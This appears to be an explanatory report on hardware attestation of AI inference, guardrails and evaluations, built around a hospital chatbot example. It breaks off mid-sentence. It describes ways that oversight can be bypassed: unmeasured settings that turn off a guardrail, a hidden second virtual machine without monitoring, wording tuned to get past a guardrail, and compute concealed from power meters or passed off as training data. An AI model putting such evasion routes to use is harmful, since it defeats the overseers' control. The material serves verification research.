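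### Firmware versions and revocation

A genuine chip may run firmware with a known security flaw, so the hospital also sets a minimum firmware version. AMD's design gives a chip a different signing key for each combination of firmware versions, and one key doesn't reveal the others, so a leaked key for old firmware shouldn't let anyone forge reports about new firmware. However, researchers have recovered the underlying secret from one older generation of chips.

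An AMD report lists several versions, and the one running can be newer than the one behind the signing key because AMD needs time after an update to make new certificates available. Asad and colleagues recommend applying the minimum to the version behind the signing key. The latest report format also lists which fixes for known vulnerabilities were active at launch and which are active now, so the hospital doesn't have to infer them from a version number.

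Chipmakers can also revoke a certificate by adding it to a signed list. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, requires them to keep local copies of Intel's verification data, including these lists and the current firmware requirements. The copies expire 30 days after download. A verifier that refreshes its copy only when it expires could accept a chip for up to a month after Intel revoked its certificate, so the hospital could ask for daily updates.

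Amazon Web Services (AWS) handles this differently for its Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that customers create inside their rented servers. AWS says the certificates expire three hours after issue, and it instructs users to turn off revocation checks during validation. The short lifetime probably serves the same purpose as those checks, since a certificate soon expires if AWS stops renewing it.

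The verifier also has to check debug settings, because debug access can let an operator look inside a running program. On AMD machines, it has to confirm that the debug setting is off. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave in debug mode produces all-zero measurements, which don't match any real expected value.

### Making the decision automatic

Software can enforce the decision by withholding a decryption key. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that rents computers from anonymous owners. Each owner receives an encrypted disk image. When the virtual machine starts, a small program sends a TDX report to a key service, which releases the disk key only if the measurements match. If the owner has altered the start-up software, the disk stays encrypted and the machine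 doesn't finish starting.

The service repeats the check with a new nonce about every 72 minutes. This confirms that a machine with the right measurements is still running, but it doesn't detect a later break-in to the program, because the launch measurement stays the same. The hospital could protect patient records the same way, by giving the key to the records only to a program with an approved m.

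### Intel, AMD and AWS compared

Intel adds a step between the measurement and the final signature. The processor gives the virtual machine an unsigned report, which the virtual machine passes to the quoting enclave, a protected Intel program on the same server. The quoting enclave confirms that the report came from that server and signs it with a key whose certificates lead to Intel, producing what Intel calls a quote. The server's operator must already have registered the machine with Intel, which issues a certificate for it.

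| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | A virtual machine | A virtual machine | A virtual machine inside a customer's rented server |
| What measures the software | The processor and Intel's TDX software | The AMD Secure Processor | The Nitro Hypervisor |
| Who signs | Intel's quoting enclave | The AMD Secure Processor | AWS's attestation service for Nitro |
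| Whose root certificate | Intel | AMD | AWS |
| Who must be honest and competent | Intel, and whoever has physical control of the server | AMD, and whoever has physical control of the server | AWS, which controls the hypervisor, the signing and the server |

An AWS report has separate fields for a nonce, a public key and other data, so the program doesn't have to combine them into one hash. It also has separate measurements of the whole enclave image, the operating system and the application, along with values that identify the rented server and its access permissions. The hospital could therefore see that an update had changed the application but not the operating system.

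### Where the cloud provider stands

Most chatbot vendors rent their servers, so a cloud provider often stands between the chip and the hospital. *Attestation: Your Platform Ceiling*, a guide for developers, ranks platforms by how much the provider can interfere with a report:

- With AWS Nitro, the provider is the root of trust. If an attacker took over AWS's signing system, they could forge reports without touching any hardware.
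- With Microsoft Azure's TDX and SEV-SNP services, Intel or AMD is the root of trust, but the virtual machine reaches the chip through an extra layer of Microsoft software. The hospital has to trust that layer as well.
- With Google Cloud's TDX service, or on a physical server that the vendor controls, the virtual machine communicates with the chip's attestation system directly.

The guide presents this ranking as a limit that no application can exceed, which is reasonable for how reports are produced. But even in the direct arrangement, the provider physically controls the server, and both AMD's and Intel's guarantees can fail against someone who attaches equipment to the machine. As Asad and colleagues describe it, the customer therefore distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it as the owner of the building.

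Some cloud providers don't want customers to identify individual chips, so AMD allows them to sign reports with a key that it issues for the provider's machines. The signature still shows that the report came from genuine AMD hardware at a given firmware version, but the hospital can't recognise a particular chip, for example to confirm that two sessions used the same one.

How much the provider's role matters depends on whom the hospital distrusts. If a small vendor rents an AWS server, AWS has little reason to lie about the vendor's chatbot, so a Nitro report is useful evidence. If the hospital buys its chatbot from AWS itself, the same kind of report is close to self-attestation, because AWS controls the software, the measurement and the signature.

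### How a GPU's report joins the CPU's

An attestation report on the main processor (the CPU) doesn't cover the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of a large model's computation. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks outside access to their memory and encrypts the connection to the CPU. According to Intel (2026), a GPU isn't a complete TEE by itself and relies on a confidential virtual machine to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data it receives.

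Schambach and colleagues set out how the virtual machine checks an NVIDIA GPU:

1. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and its measurements. It signs the report with a key that it generated at start-up, and a permanent identity key inside the GPU signs that key in turn.
3. The verifier follows the certificates to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
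4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.

The hospital also has to know that both reports describe the same machine. Otherwise the vendor could combine a good CPU report with a report from a GPU in another machine. Patidar and colleagues solve this by nesting the GPU's report in the CPU's. Software in the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and puts it in the field of the TDX quote reserved for data from the program. That field holds only 64 bytes, so an implementation would normally put a hash there and send the full report separately. The CPU's signature then covers the GPU's evidence, and the measurement identifies the software that collected it.

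Intel's online verification service, Trust Authority, also combines results. It checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. The result gives a single pass or fail for all of them, then details for each, such as whether the nonce matched and whether debugging was off. This is easier for a hospital than writing its own verifier, but every check then depends on both companies' services. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's doesn't issue a result. Operators can run the GPU verification locally, but it still needs reference values and certificate checks from NVIDIA.

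### Several GPUs at once

The largest models need several GPUs, and the links between them have to be safe too. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, has a mode for this called Protected PCIe. NVIDIA describes it as putting eight GPUs and four switches under one confidential virtual machine, with attestation for both the GPUs and the switches. It doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, but it keeps other customers out by giving the whole group to one customer.

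The newer Blackwell generation has encryption hardware for NVLink, so customers can share a server. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight Blackwell B300 GPUs, which its owner can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran computations on confidential groups of two, and two such groups worked side by side with neither group's GPUs visible to the other. A group of four started correctly and reported healthy links, but they didn't run a computation on it, and a software fault prevented them from testing all eight together. A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reports working eight-GPU systems with the related B200.

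Yin and Wang also found that a customer can verify the CPU, each GPU and the apparent health of the links, but not the program that divides the GPUs into groups or the routing tables that determine where data on the links can go. Both belong to the server's operator and sit outside the confidential virtual machine. A hospital whose chatbot uses several B300 GPUs therefore has to trust the operator in a way it wouldn't with a single GPU.

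NVIDIA's latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA says confidential computing covers the whole rack. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the companies adopting the technology. Yin and Wang's tests don't show whether Rubin closes the gap they found in Blackwell, so a hospital should ask the vendor whether its attestation reports include the routing configuration.

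### One accepted report and one rejected report

Suppose the hospital's vendor runs the chatbot on an AMD server with one NVIDIA GPU. All hash values and version numbers in this example are made up. Real AMD measurements have 96 characters rather than four.

Before the service opens, the hospital's auditor reads the published source and confirms that every reply passes through G, that the program loads only weights with the same hash as the model the evaluators tested, that it verifies the GPU's report before using the GPU, and that nobody at the vendor can log in to the virtual machine. The auditor then builds the program, gets m = 7c1e and finds the same value in the public log. The hospital stores this value, AMD's root certificate and a minimum firmware version of 24.

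On Monday a patient opens the chat. The hospital's system sends the nonce n = 91d4. The program creates a session key with the hash k = 3ab0 and asks the chip to sign r = Hash(n, k) = 5f67. On Thursday the hospital repeats the process with a new nonce, and the program uses a new session key.

| Check | Expected | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Lead to the stored AMD root; none revoked | Valid | Valid |
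| Firmware version | 24 or higher | 25 | 25 |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Off |
| Hash of nonce and session key, r | The hospital's own calculation for that session | 5f67, a match | 88e2, a match |
| Measurement, m | 7c1e | 7c1e | b20f |
| Decision | | Accept | Refuse |

On Monday everything matches, so the hospital's system sends the patient's question. When the reply is ready, the program requests a second report that also includes d = Hash(question, reply) = e802. The hospital calculates d from its own copy of the conversation, gets e802 and files the report. If a dispute arises later, the hospital can show that program 7c1e produced this reply to this question.

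Thursday's report is fresh and comes from a real AMD chip with current firmware. But the vendor has removed one of G's rules after complaints that the chatbot refused too many questions, so the new build has a different measurement. The hospital's system closes the connection before sending any patient data. The vendor can't get around this by resending Monday's report, because 5f67 contains Monday's nonce and session key.

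The value b20f doesn't show what changed. Even a spelling correction would have produced a new measurement. The hospital's staff can look up b20f in the public log and ask the auditor to build and examine that version. Patients have no chatbot until the auditor approves it, so the contract should require the vendor to publish each update some days before deploying it.

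## What attested inference proves and what it leaves open

When the hospital's system accepted Monday's report, it confirmed that a genuine AMD chip had loaded program 7c1e and that this program had attested to one reply. The hospital wants to know whether patients can safely use the chatbot. Answering that from the report takes several inferences, even if the chip works as designed and nobody can forge its reports. Each inference needs something a valid report doesn't supply.

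| Step | Conclusion | What the inference needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approved program started on a genuine chip | A trustworthy list of approved measurements |
| 2 | The approved program is still in control | No exploitable flaw, and no unmeasured part that changes what the program does |
| 3 | The evaluated model wrote this reply and G screened it | Code that really checks the weights and calls G, and honest answers from any outside service it uses |
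| 4 | G screened every reply that patients received | No unscreened copy in service, and no patient sent to one |
| 5 | Harmful replies are rare | Good tests of the model and G together |
| 6 | The chatbot is safe enough to use | A sensible definition of harm, and staff who can deal with the harm that remains |

Small doubts about each requirement add up. If the hospital were 95% sure of each of the six requirements, and they were independent, it would be only 74% sure that all six held. Making one certain would raise that to 77%.

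Even step 1 depends on who keeps the list of approved measurements. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs an attested system for a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. The agency signs a list of approved hashes for the model, the prompt and the scoring rubric, and stores it in a public log. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the list, and would prefer that a regulator or another outside body maintain it. The hospital avoided this problem by having its own auditor approve 7c1e.

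### What a report can prove about one reply

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, define the claim behind an attested reply exactly. Let q be the question, M the model, T the tokenizer (the program that turns text into the numbers a model works on) and r the reply. The claim is

r = M(T(q))

and the signed evidence contains hashes of q, M, T and r, plus the GPU's own report if the model runs on one. In a conversation the model also reads the earlier messages, H, so the claim becomes

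r = M(T(H, q))

and the evidence includes a hash of the conversation. The hospital would need this second version. A patient who asks "can I take two?" gets an answer that depends on which medicine they mentioned earlier, and an investigator who couldn't confirm the earlier messages couldn't tell whether the answer was reasonable.

Neither formula has a separate term for the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model. A vendor could delete the instruction to send patients with chest pain to an emergency department without changing the hash of the weights. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses this by signing one hash of the system prompt, inputs, model and output. A second model then checks whether the output leaks private information, and a further attestation ties the result to that output. With the same construction,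 the hospital could confirm that guardrail G had checked the reply the patient read, rather than a harmless one the vendor had substituted.

Glacis' *AI attestation, explained* argues that hardware attestation shows which code is running but not what a system decided on a particular request, such as whether a policy stopped an agent from deleting a record. Glacis sells a product to fill that gap. Its argument is right about a report that contains only a launch measurement. But a program can put its decision in the part of the report reserved for its own data, as these designs do, so whether the gap exists depends on what the program includes.

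### Approved programs that misbehave

All of this evidence is only as trustworthy as the measured program. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion", and it stays the same even if someone breaks into 7c1e. An attacker who gets into the program before it requests its report can make it put the attacker's session key in that report. The hospital would then find a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh nonce, and would open an encrypted connection to the attacker.

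Other failures don't require a bug in the usual sense. The security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's attested AI service before its launch and found several vulnerabilities, which Meta has patched. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), concludes that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability. Suppose 7c1e reads a setting called "guardrail mode" from the server when it starts. The vendor could change the setting to "off" without changing the program, and the hospital would still see 7c1e. To prevent this, the program has to measure such settings or reject any value except the approved one.

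*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a similar problem with checking model weights. Operators often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. If the program hashes the weights too early during loading, it may miss a change that affects the model's behaviour, and two quite different models can have the same hash. Gloria Z thinks attestation is perhaps most likely to fail through gaps in what the measurement covers, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to break any cryptography.

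Another gap arises when the measured program relies on an outside service. In the guardrail prototype by Jin and colleagues, the program sent text to other companies' servers, which ran both the agent's model and the Llama Guard classifier. Anyone could verify from the program's code that it called those servers. An encrypted connection could also confirm which company answered, but not which model that company ran.

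A signature from the remote company would be weaker evidence than it seems. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements that link a request sent to an AI service with the service's reply. According to the proposal, such a statement doesn't prove, among other things, which exact weights were used or that there were no hidden prompts, and a dishonest signer can still sign. If the hospital relied on one, a link in its hardware-based chain would be a self-attestation. For stronger evidence, the remote service would have to produce its own attestation report, and 7c1e would have to check it before using the answer.

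### Running a guardrail and having a good one

Step 5 is the first step about effectiveness rather than execution. In Bicakci's example, a chip can confirm that the agency applied a scoring rubric to every applicant, but this doesn't correct flaws in the rubric or biases that the model picked up in training.

Attestation can even help a dishonest developer mislead users. Jin and colleagues' design requires the guardrail's source code to be public, so that users can compute the measurement they expect. A developer can therefore privately test wording until some of it gets past the guardrail, then publish misleading advice with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

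Hardware can support claim (c), that harmful medical advice is rare, in one indirect way. Chantasantitam and colleagues also define an attested evaluation, whose evidence includes hashes of the model, the test questions and the score. If the model's hash in that evidence matches the hash behind a patient's reply, the hospital knows that the model giving advice is the one that was tested. This protects against a vendor that tests one model and deploys a cheaper, less careful one. But it doesn't make the test questions more like patients' questions, and the score is weak evidence about the chatbot if the evaluators used a different system prompt or left out G.

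Step 6 would remain even if the tests were excellent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about treaties. Even if a verifier proved that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, governments would still need a separate analysis to decide whether that limit addressed the danger that concerned them.

### Proving that nothing else happened

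Reports cannot prove claim (b), because it covers every reply. Even a million valid reports do not rule out another reply that went out unscreened and has no report. Signed receipts have the same limitation.

The vendor could send such a reply without tampering with the approved program. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model or no monitoring. The approved machine can't detect the second one because the hardware isolation that protects patients' data also separates the two machines from each other.

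Designers can prove that nothing within a single machine bypasses a check. Thomas and colleagues built a system that filters email passing from a restricted network to an open one. They required the filter to be on the only path between the two, and used the operating system's access rules to let only one program receive from the restricted network and only one program send to the open one. An attestation can cover those rules, but measuring one machine doesn't show what its owner does with another.

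The hospital can get around this for its own patients because it controls their connection to the chatbot. Its system can require a report for each reply and withhold any reply that lacks one. The hospital then has a finite list of replies to check, and an unscreened copy of the chatbot elsewhere can't reach these patients. The arrangement fails if staff switch off the check during an outage, and it doesn't protect patients who use the vendor's own app.

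Those patients have to rely on the vendor's software to send them to an attested machine. An operator that controls the routing could single out one patient, or one region, for a machine with weaker protection. The review summarised in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) noted that someone could target WhatsApp users by region, though Trail of Bits rated this as informational rather than a vulnerability. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets a useful standard for such systems, which is that any attempt to change the privacy guarantee must either make the service stop working or become publicly discoverable. Making the service stop requires an app that refuses unattested machines, and making the change discoverable requires a public log of approved programs that outsiders read.

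### Accounting for the rest of the computers

A regulator has a harder task because it isn't a party to the conversations. It may want to know that a company isn't running a dangerous model for anyone or secretly training a new one. Gloria Z wrote an essay about this case during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty to restrict the most dangerous AI development. The essay, which doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views, divides the regulator's task into checking that a company's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete.

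Attestation helps with accuracy and, after a review of the code, with following the rules. Completeness is much harder, as a rough calculation in the essay shows. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and suppose the company hides 1% of that capacity:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.01 = 10<sup>17</sup> hidden operations a second

MIRI's proposed treaty has a strict threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The hidden 1% would reach it in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days. GPUs rarely run at full speed, so reaching it would probably take longer, but a regulator that had accounted for 99% of the data centre could still miss a violation.

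The usual proposal for checking that the machines did no undeclared work is compute accounting. The verifier adds up all the work it has confirmed, subtracts the total from what the machines could have done, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The verifier could mistake an honest operator's repeated calculations for spare capacity, and a dishonest operator could claim repeated calculations to explain undeclared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes devices that issue receipts for each piece of work, acknowledges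 another open problem, which is that an operator might bring in the results of undeclared computing disguised as training data.

A power meter outside the machines would give the verifier evidence that the operator's software can't alter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The meter can miss work because the energy used per operation varies. Even within a single number format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the values the chip was multiplying. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

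In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. Real schedules may never reach this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity. When they gave the verifier every extra power they considered, including rerunning the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059, which is still about six times the share in Gloria Z's example.

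Other evidence could narrow the gap further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a known cluster of AI chips, but doesn't cover undeclared computers. Attestation is no use for a hidden data centre, because the verifier doesn't know there is a chip to query. Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden sites partly through protected whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence work. They consider these methods closer to ready than the technical ones, but are uncertain how effective they would be.

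Compute accounting suits large projects, such as those Baker and colleagues consider, which occupy thousands of chips for months. But a vendor might run an unscreened medical chatbot on a single GPU. If the hospital is worried about patients outside its system, its auditor could compare the vendor's cloud bills with the list of attested machines, inspect how the app chooses a server, and send unannounced test questions through the app.

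### The hospital's three claims

The second column of this table assumes that the auditor has read the measured code and that it does its job.

| Claim | What the reports prove | What they leave open | Evidence for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The model in service is the one that was evaluated | The attested program answered using weights with the evaluated model's hash | Whether the system prompt and settings also match; which model answers people on other connections | Hashes of the prompt and settings; an app that refuses unattested machines |
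| (b) G screens every reply | G ran on each reply that has a report | Replies without a report; what a remote classifier really ran | A report for every reply shown; an attestation from the remote service |
| (c) Harmful medical advice is rare | At most, that the model in service earned a given score on a given test | Whether the test resembles patients' questions; how much harm G misses | Clinicians' scores for a sample of real conversations; incident reports |

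### How far up a safety ladder attestation belongs

The best argument for attestation is that without it, a vendor could make many false statements at no risk. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways for a company to save money without changing the product's name. It could use a smaller model when demand is high, compress the weights, skip some of the model's layers, cut the time allowed for reasoning, or return a stored answer to a similar question. If the company does this only occasionally, a customer can't detect it from the replies. Once the weights and the program have known hashes, the company could get away with most of these only by finding a flaw in the approved program or the hardware. Attestation also catches honest mistakes, such as setting up a server with last month's version.

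This protection is easy to repeat, since software can check a report for every reply. Attestation can also protect patients' privacy. Gloria Z argues that regulators can enforce safety rules without reading people's conversations if they can verify that every conversation on an attested machine passes through the required filters and logs. Companies already build such systems because customers will pay for privacy, so regulators could reuse much of the work.

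These are good reasons to want attestation, but they don't make it the highest level of safety assurance. People expect each level to include the ones below it, and hardware attestation doesn't include an auditor's judgment that G is any good or a clinician's finding that the advice is sound. A vendor with flawless attestation reports and a poor guardrail may be more dangerous than one with a good guardrail and only a signed letter.

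Attested inference is also too narrow in scope to meet the highest audit level proposed by Brundage and colleagues, which is meant to rule out significant deception by the company as a whole. A company can be truthful about one attested component and lie about another. Gloria Z is much more optimistic about TEEs but still lists complete accounting among the problems without a settled design, and considers trust in the chipmakers' keys another major unsolved problem.

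Hardware attestation therefore deserves a high grade for steps 1 to 3 if someone competent has reviewed the code, because it gives much stronger evidence than the vendor's word. It does little for steps 5 and 6. At step 4, its value depends on who controls the connection. The hospital can enforce attestation for its own patients, but for people who use the vendor's app, the hospital may have only a signed promise that no unscreened copy exists. A valid report from the approved copy doesn't make that promise more credible.

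## Prototypes that attest AI evaluations and guardrails

Several research teams have built systems that attest a safety test, a guardrail or the steps that produced a model. Their experiments give the hospital a rough idea of what such evidence costs, how much it slows a chatbot down, and which parts of a claim it does not cover. Most are small systems, and in most cases their own designers tested them.

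### Laminator

Many developers publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's training data, test scores and intended use. A model card is a self-attestation, so a dishonest developer can write any score in it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) makes the entries checkable by running a short script inside an Intel SGX enclave, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The script does one job, hashes its inputs and outputs, and has the hardware sign the hashes. Separate enclaves are used for describing a dataset, training a model, scoring it and answering a query.

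A buyer can link the resulting reports through the hashes they share, for example to confirm that a reply came from the model that earned a given score. Ordinary signed certificates can cover claims that no computation can check. For example, a medical college could certify that a set of test questions is suitable for patient-facing chatbots.

The largest model in the experiments had about 15 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while language models typically have billions. *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides by Asokan, one of Laminator's designers, reports that attestation added at most 0.35% to the time needed to train or score a model. Attestation added between 39% and 3,955% to the time needed for a single answer, because these small models answer much faster than the hardware can sign.

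The designers reduced the overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17% by having the program create its own signing key, attest that key once, and sign each answer with it. The hospital could use the same method to get a signed record of every reply with little overhead. However, an attacker who later broke into the program and stole the key could sign false records until someone replaced it.

### Attestable Audits

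Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied the idea to language models and to a dispute that often holds up outside testing. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass. The design has three protocols:

1. Prepare (optional): a TEE receives the encrypted model, compresses it and signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
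2. Audit: the developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation report, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a report that goes into a public log.
3. Inference: a TEE loads a model, stops if the hash differs from the audited one, and returns each reply with a report that links the model, question, reply and score.

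The Prepare protocol shows that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If a vendor audits the compressed version and serves the original, patients are using a model that the audit did not test. The hospital should therefore require the served model's hash to match the audited model's hash.

The published listings are also simplified, and Schnabl and colleagues say they omit details such as protection against replayed messages. In the audit listing, the signed data include the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the report covers all three according to the accompanying description. A real system would need to sign the score too, because otherwise an operator could publish a better score next to a valid signature.

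Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and an uncompressed one on an NVIDIA L40S graphics chip.

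| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The table doesn't support the second figure. The enclave does cost 2.2 times as much as the plain four-core CPU, but the 21.7 compares that plain CPU with the GPU. Comparing the enclave with the GPU gives

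$5.80 / $0.12 ≈ 48

Most of this gap arose because Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU and the model had to run on a CPU, not because of attestation. The enclave itself cut speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the price. At 1.84 tokens a second, a patient would wait more than two minutes for a 250-token answer, so this set-up is suitable for short tests but not for a chatbot.

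The enclave had no visible effect on the quality of the answers. With 500 questions, the margin of error on MMLU is about ±4 percentage points, which is enough to explain the differences between the three CPU runs. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the GPU's higher score to the uncompressed model and a difference in how much text the model could process at once. They expected a GPU version of their system to have an overhead as low as fivefold, and more recent measurements show a much lower overhead.

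### PAL\*M

Chantasantitam and colleagues, including three of Laminator's designers, built such a GPU system, called PAL\*M. It runs on an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100, and the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters. PAL\*M can attest most of the steps between a raw dataset and a model's reply.

| Operation | What the evidence links | Added time, data in memory | Added time, data on disk |
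|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a dataset | The dataset and a statistic about it | Under 0.1% | 74% |
| Preparing a dataset | The original and processed versions | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training | The dataset, settings and finished model | Under 0.1% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | The original model, new data and adjusted model | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1% to 2% |
| Evaluation (MMLU) | The model, test questions and score | 1% to 3% | 8% to 13% |

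Compressing a model, which needs no dataset, took 5% longer. A session of 50 questions took 4% to 13% longer, depending on the model, and a single attested answer took 84% to 198% longer.

These percentages are higher than the published ones because the table above divides the added time by the normal running time. Chantasantitam and colleagues divide it by the total time, which already includes the added time. They report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but even by their method, their own tables reach 11.4% for a session and 66% for a single answer. The single answer took 43 seconds instead of 15, about three times as long.

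Nearly all of that delay was the 27 seconds spent hashing the model's weights, about 15 gigabytes. In the 50-question session the program apparently hashed them only once, so the delay averaged about 0.6 seconds per question. The timings also suggest that the session ended with one report covering everything. The hospital wants a report for each reply, and producing one took close to a second, so the vendor might prefer Laminator's method of attesting a key once.

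The high costs for data on disk come from a security problem. Training sets are often too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. If it hashed the whole dataset beforehand, the machine's operator could change a record between the hashing and the training. PAL\*M instead hashes each record, together with its position in the dataset, at the moment of reading, and multiplies the results:

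H = h(record<sub>1</sub>, 1) × h(record<sub>2</sub>, 2) × … × h(record<sub>n</sub>, n)

The multiplication uses arithmetic based on a very large prime number. The product is the same in whatever order the program reads the records, but it changes if someone alters a record or swaps two of them. Processing each record this way takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 43 milliseconds of computation per record in training, but not compared with the 4 milliseconds needed to gather a simple statistic.

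### Proof-of-guardrail

The prototype by Jin and colleagues comes closest to attesting claim (b), that guardrail G screens every reply. They wanted a developer to be able to prove, without revealing the rest of the product, that a public guardrail ran. The hardware therefore measures a program that contains the guardrail and a proxy, which relays traffic to the AI model. The developer's own agent, including its private instructions, loads afterwards and isn't measured. The agent can reach a model only through the proxy, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and replies.

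Jin and colleagues simulated tampering with the guardrail's code, the signed report and the reply, and the checks detected every attempt. They did not test an agent that attacks the program from inside, but they warn that an agent able to run commands in the enclave might bypass the guardrail. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions.

The delay was measured on AWS Nitro Enclaves with an open-source agent, OpenClaw, and two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

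| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Reply, fact test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The percentages are rough because response times varied widely between requests.

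The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. The enclave needs the larger machine because it keeps its entire operating system and software in memory. This comes to about $140 a month instead of $8, a small difference for a hospital.

The cost was this low because the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, so the attestation report covers the calls to them but not their weights. The vendor could run an 8-billion-parameter guardrail inside a Nitro Enclave, but it would be about as slow as the models in Attestable Audits. The alternative, a confidential GPU, costs far more than 19 cents an hour.

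Another gap in the public demonstration, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, is that its reports include a hash of the reply but leave out the user's question. The general design can include the question, and the hospital should insist on that.

The guardrails themselves were mediocre. Llama Guard had a recall of only 0.54 on unsafe content and a precision of 0.59, so about 41 of every 100 items it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false answers but also rejected 39% of the true ones, so a medical chatbot with such a fact checker would withhold a lot of sound advice.

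### The cost of confidential GPUs

A vendor that wants to attest its own model at a usable speed needs a GPU in confidential mode. Published estimates of how much this mode slows the GPU differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an H100 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput in tokens per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on the same type of chip on Google Cloud, and its figures work out to losses of 15% and 17%. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35% to 63% on the newer H200.

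*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation of the delay confidential mode adds. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same B200 server with the mode on and off. The GPU calculated at the same speed either way. The delay came from communication, because in confidential mode the CPU and GPU encrypt everything they send each other, and each command took about 12 microseconds longer.

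That adds up quickly. A model writes one token at a time, and in one test each step took about 185 commands:

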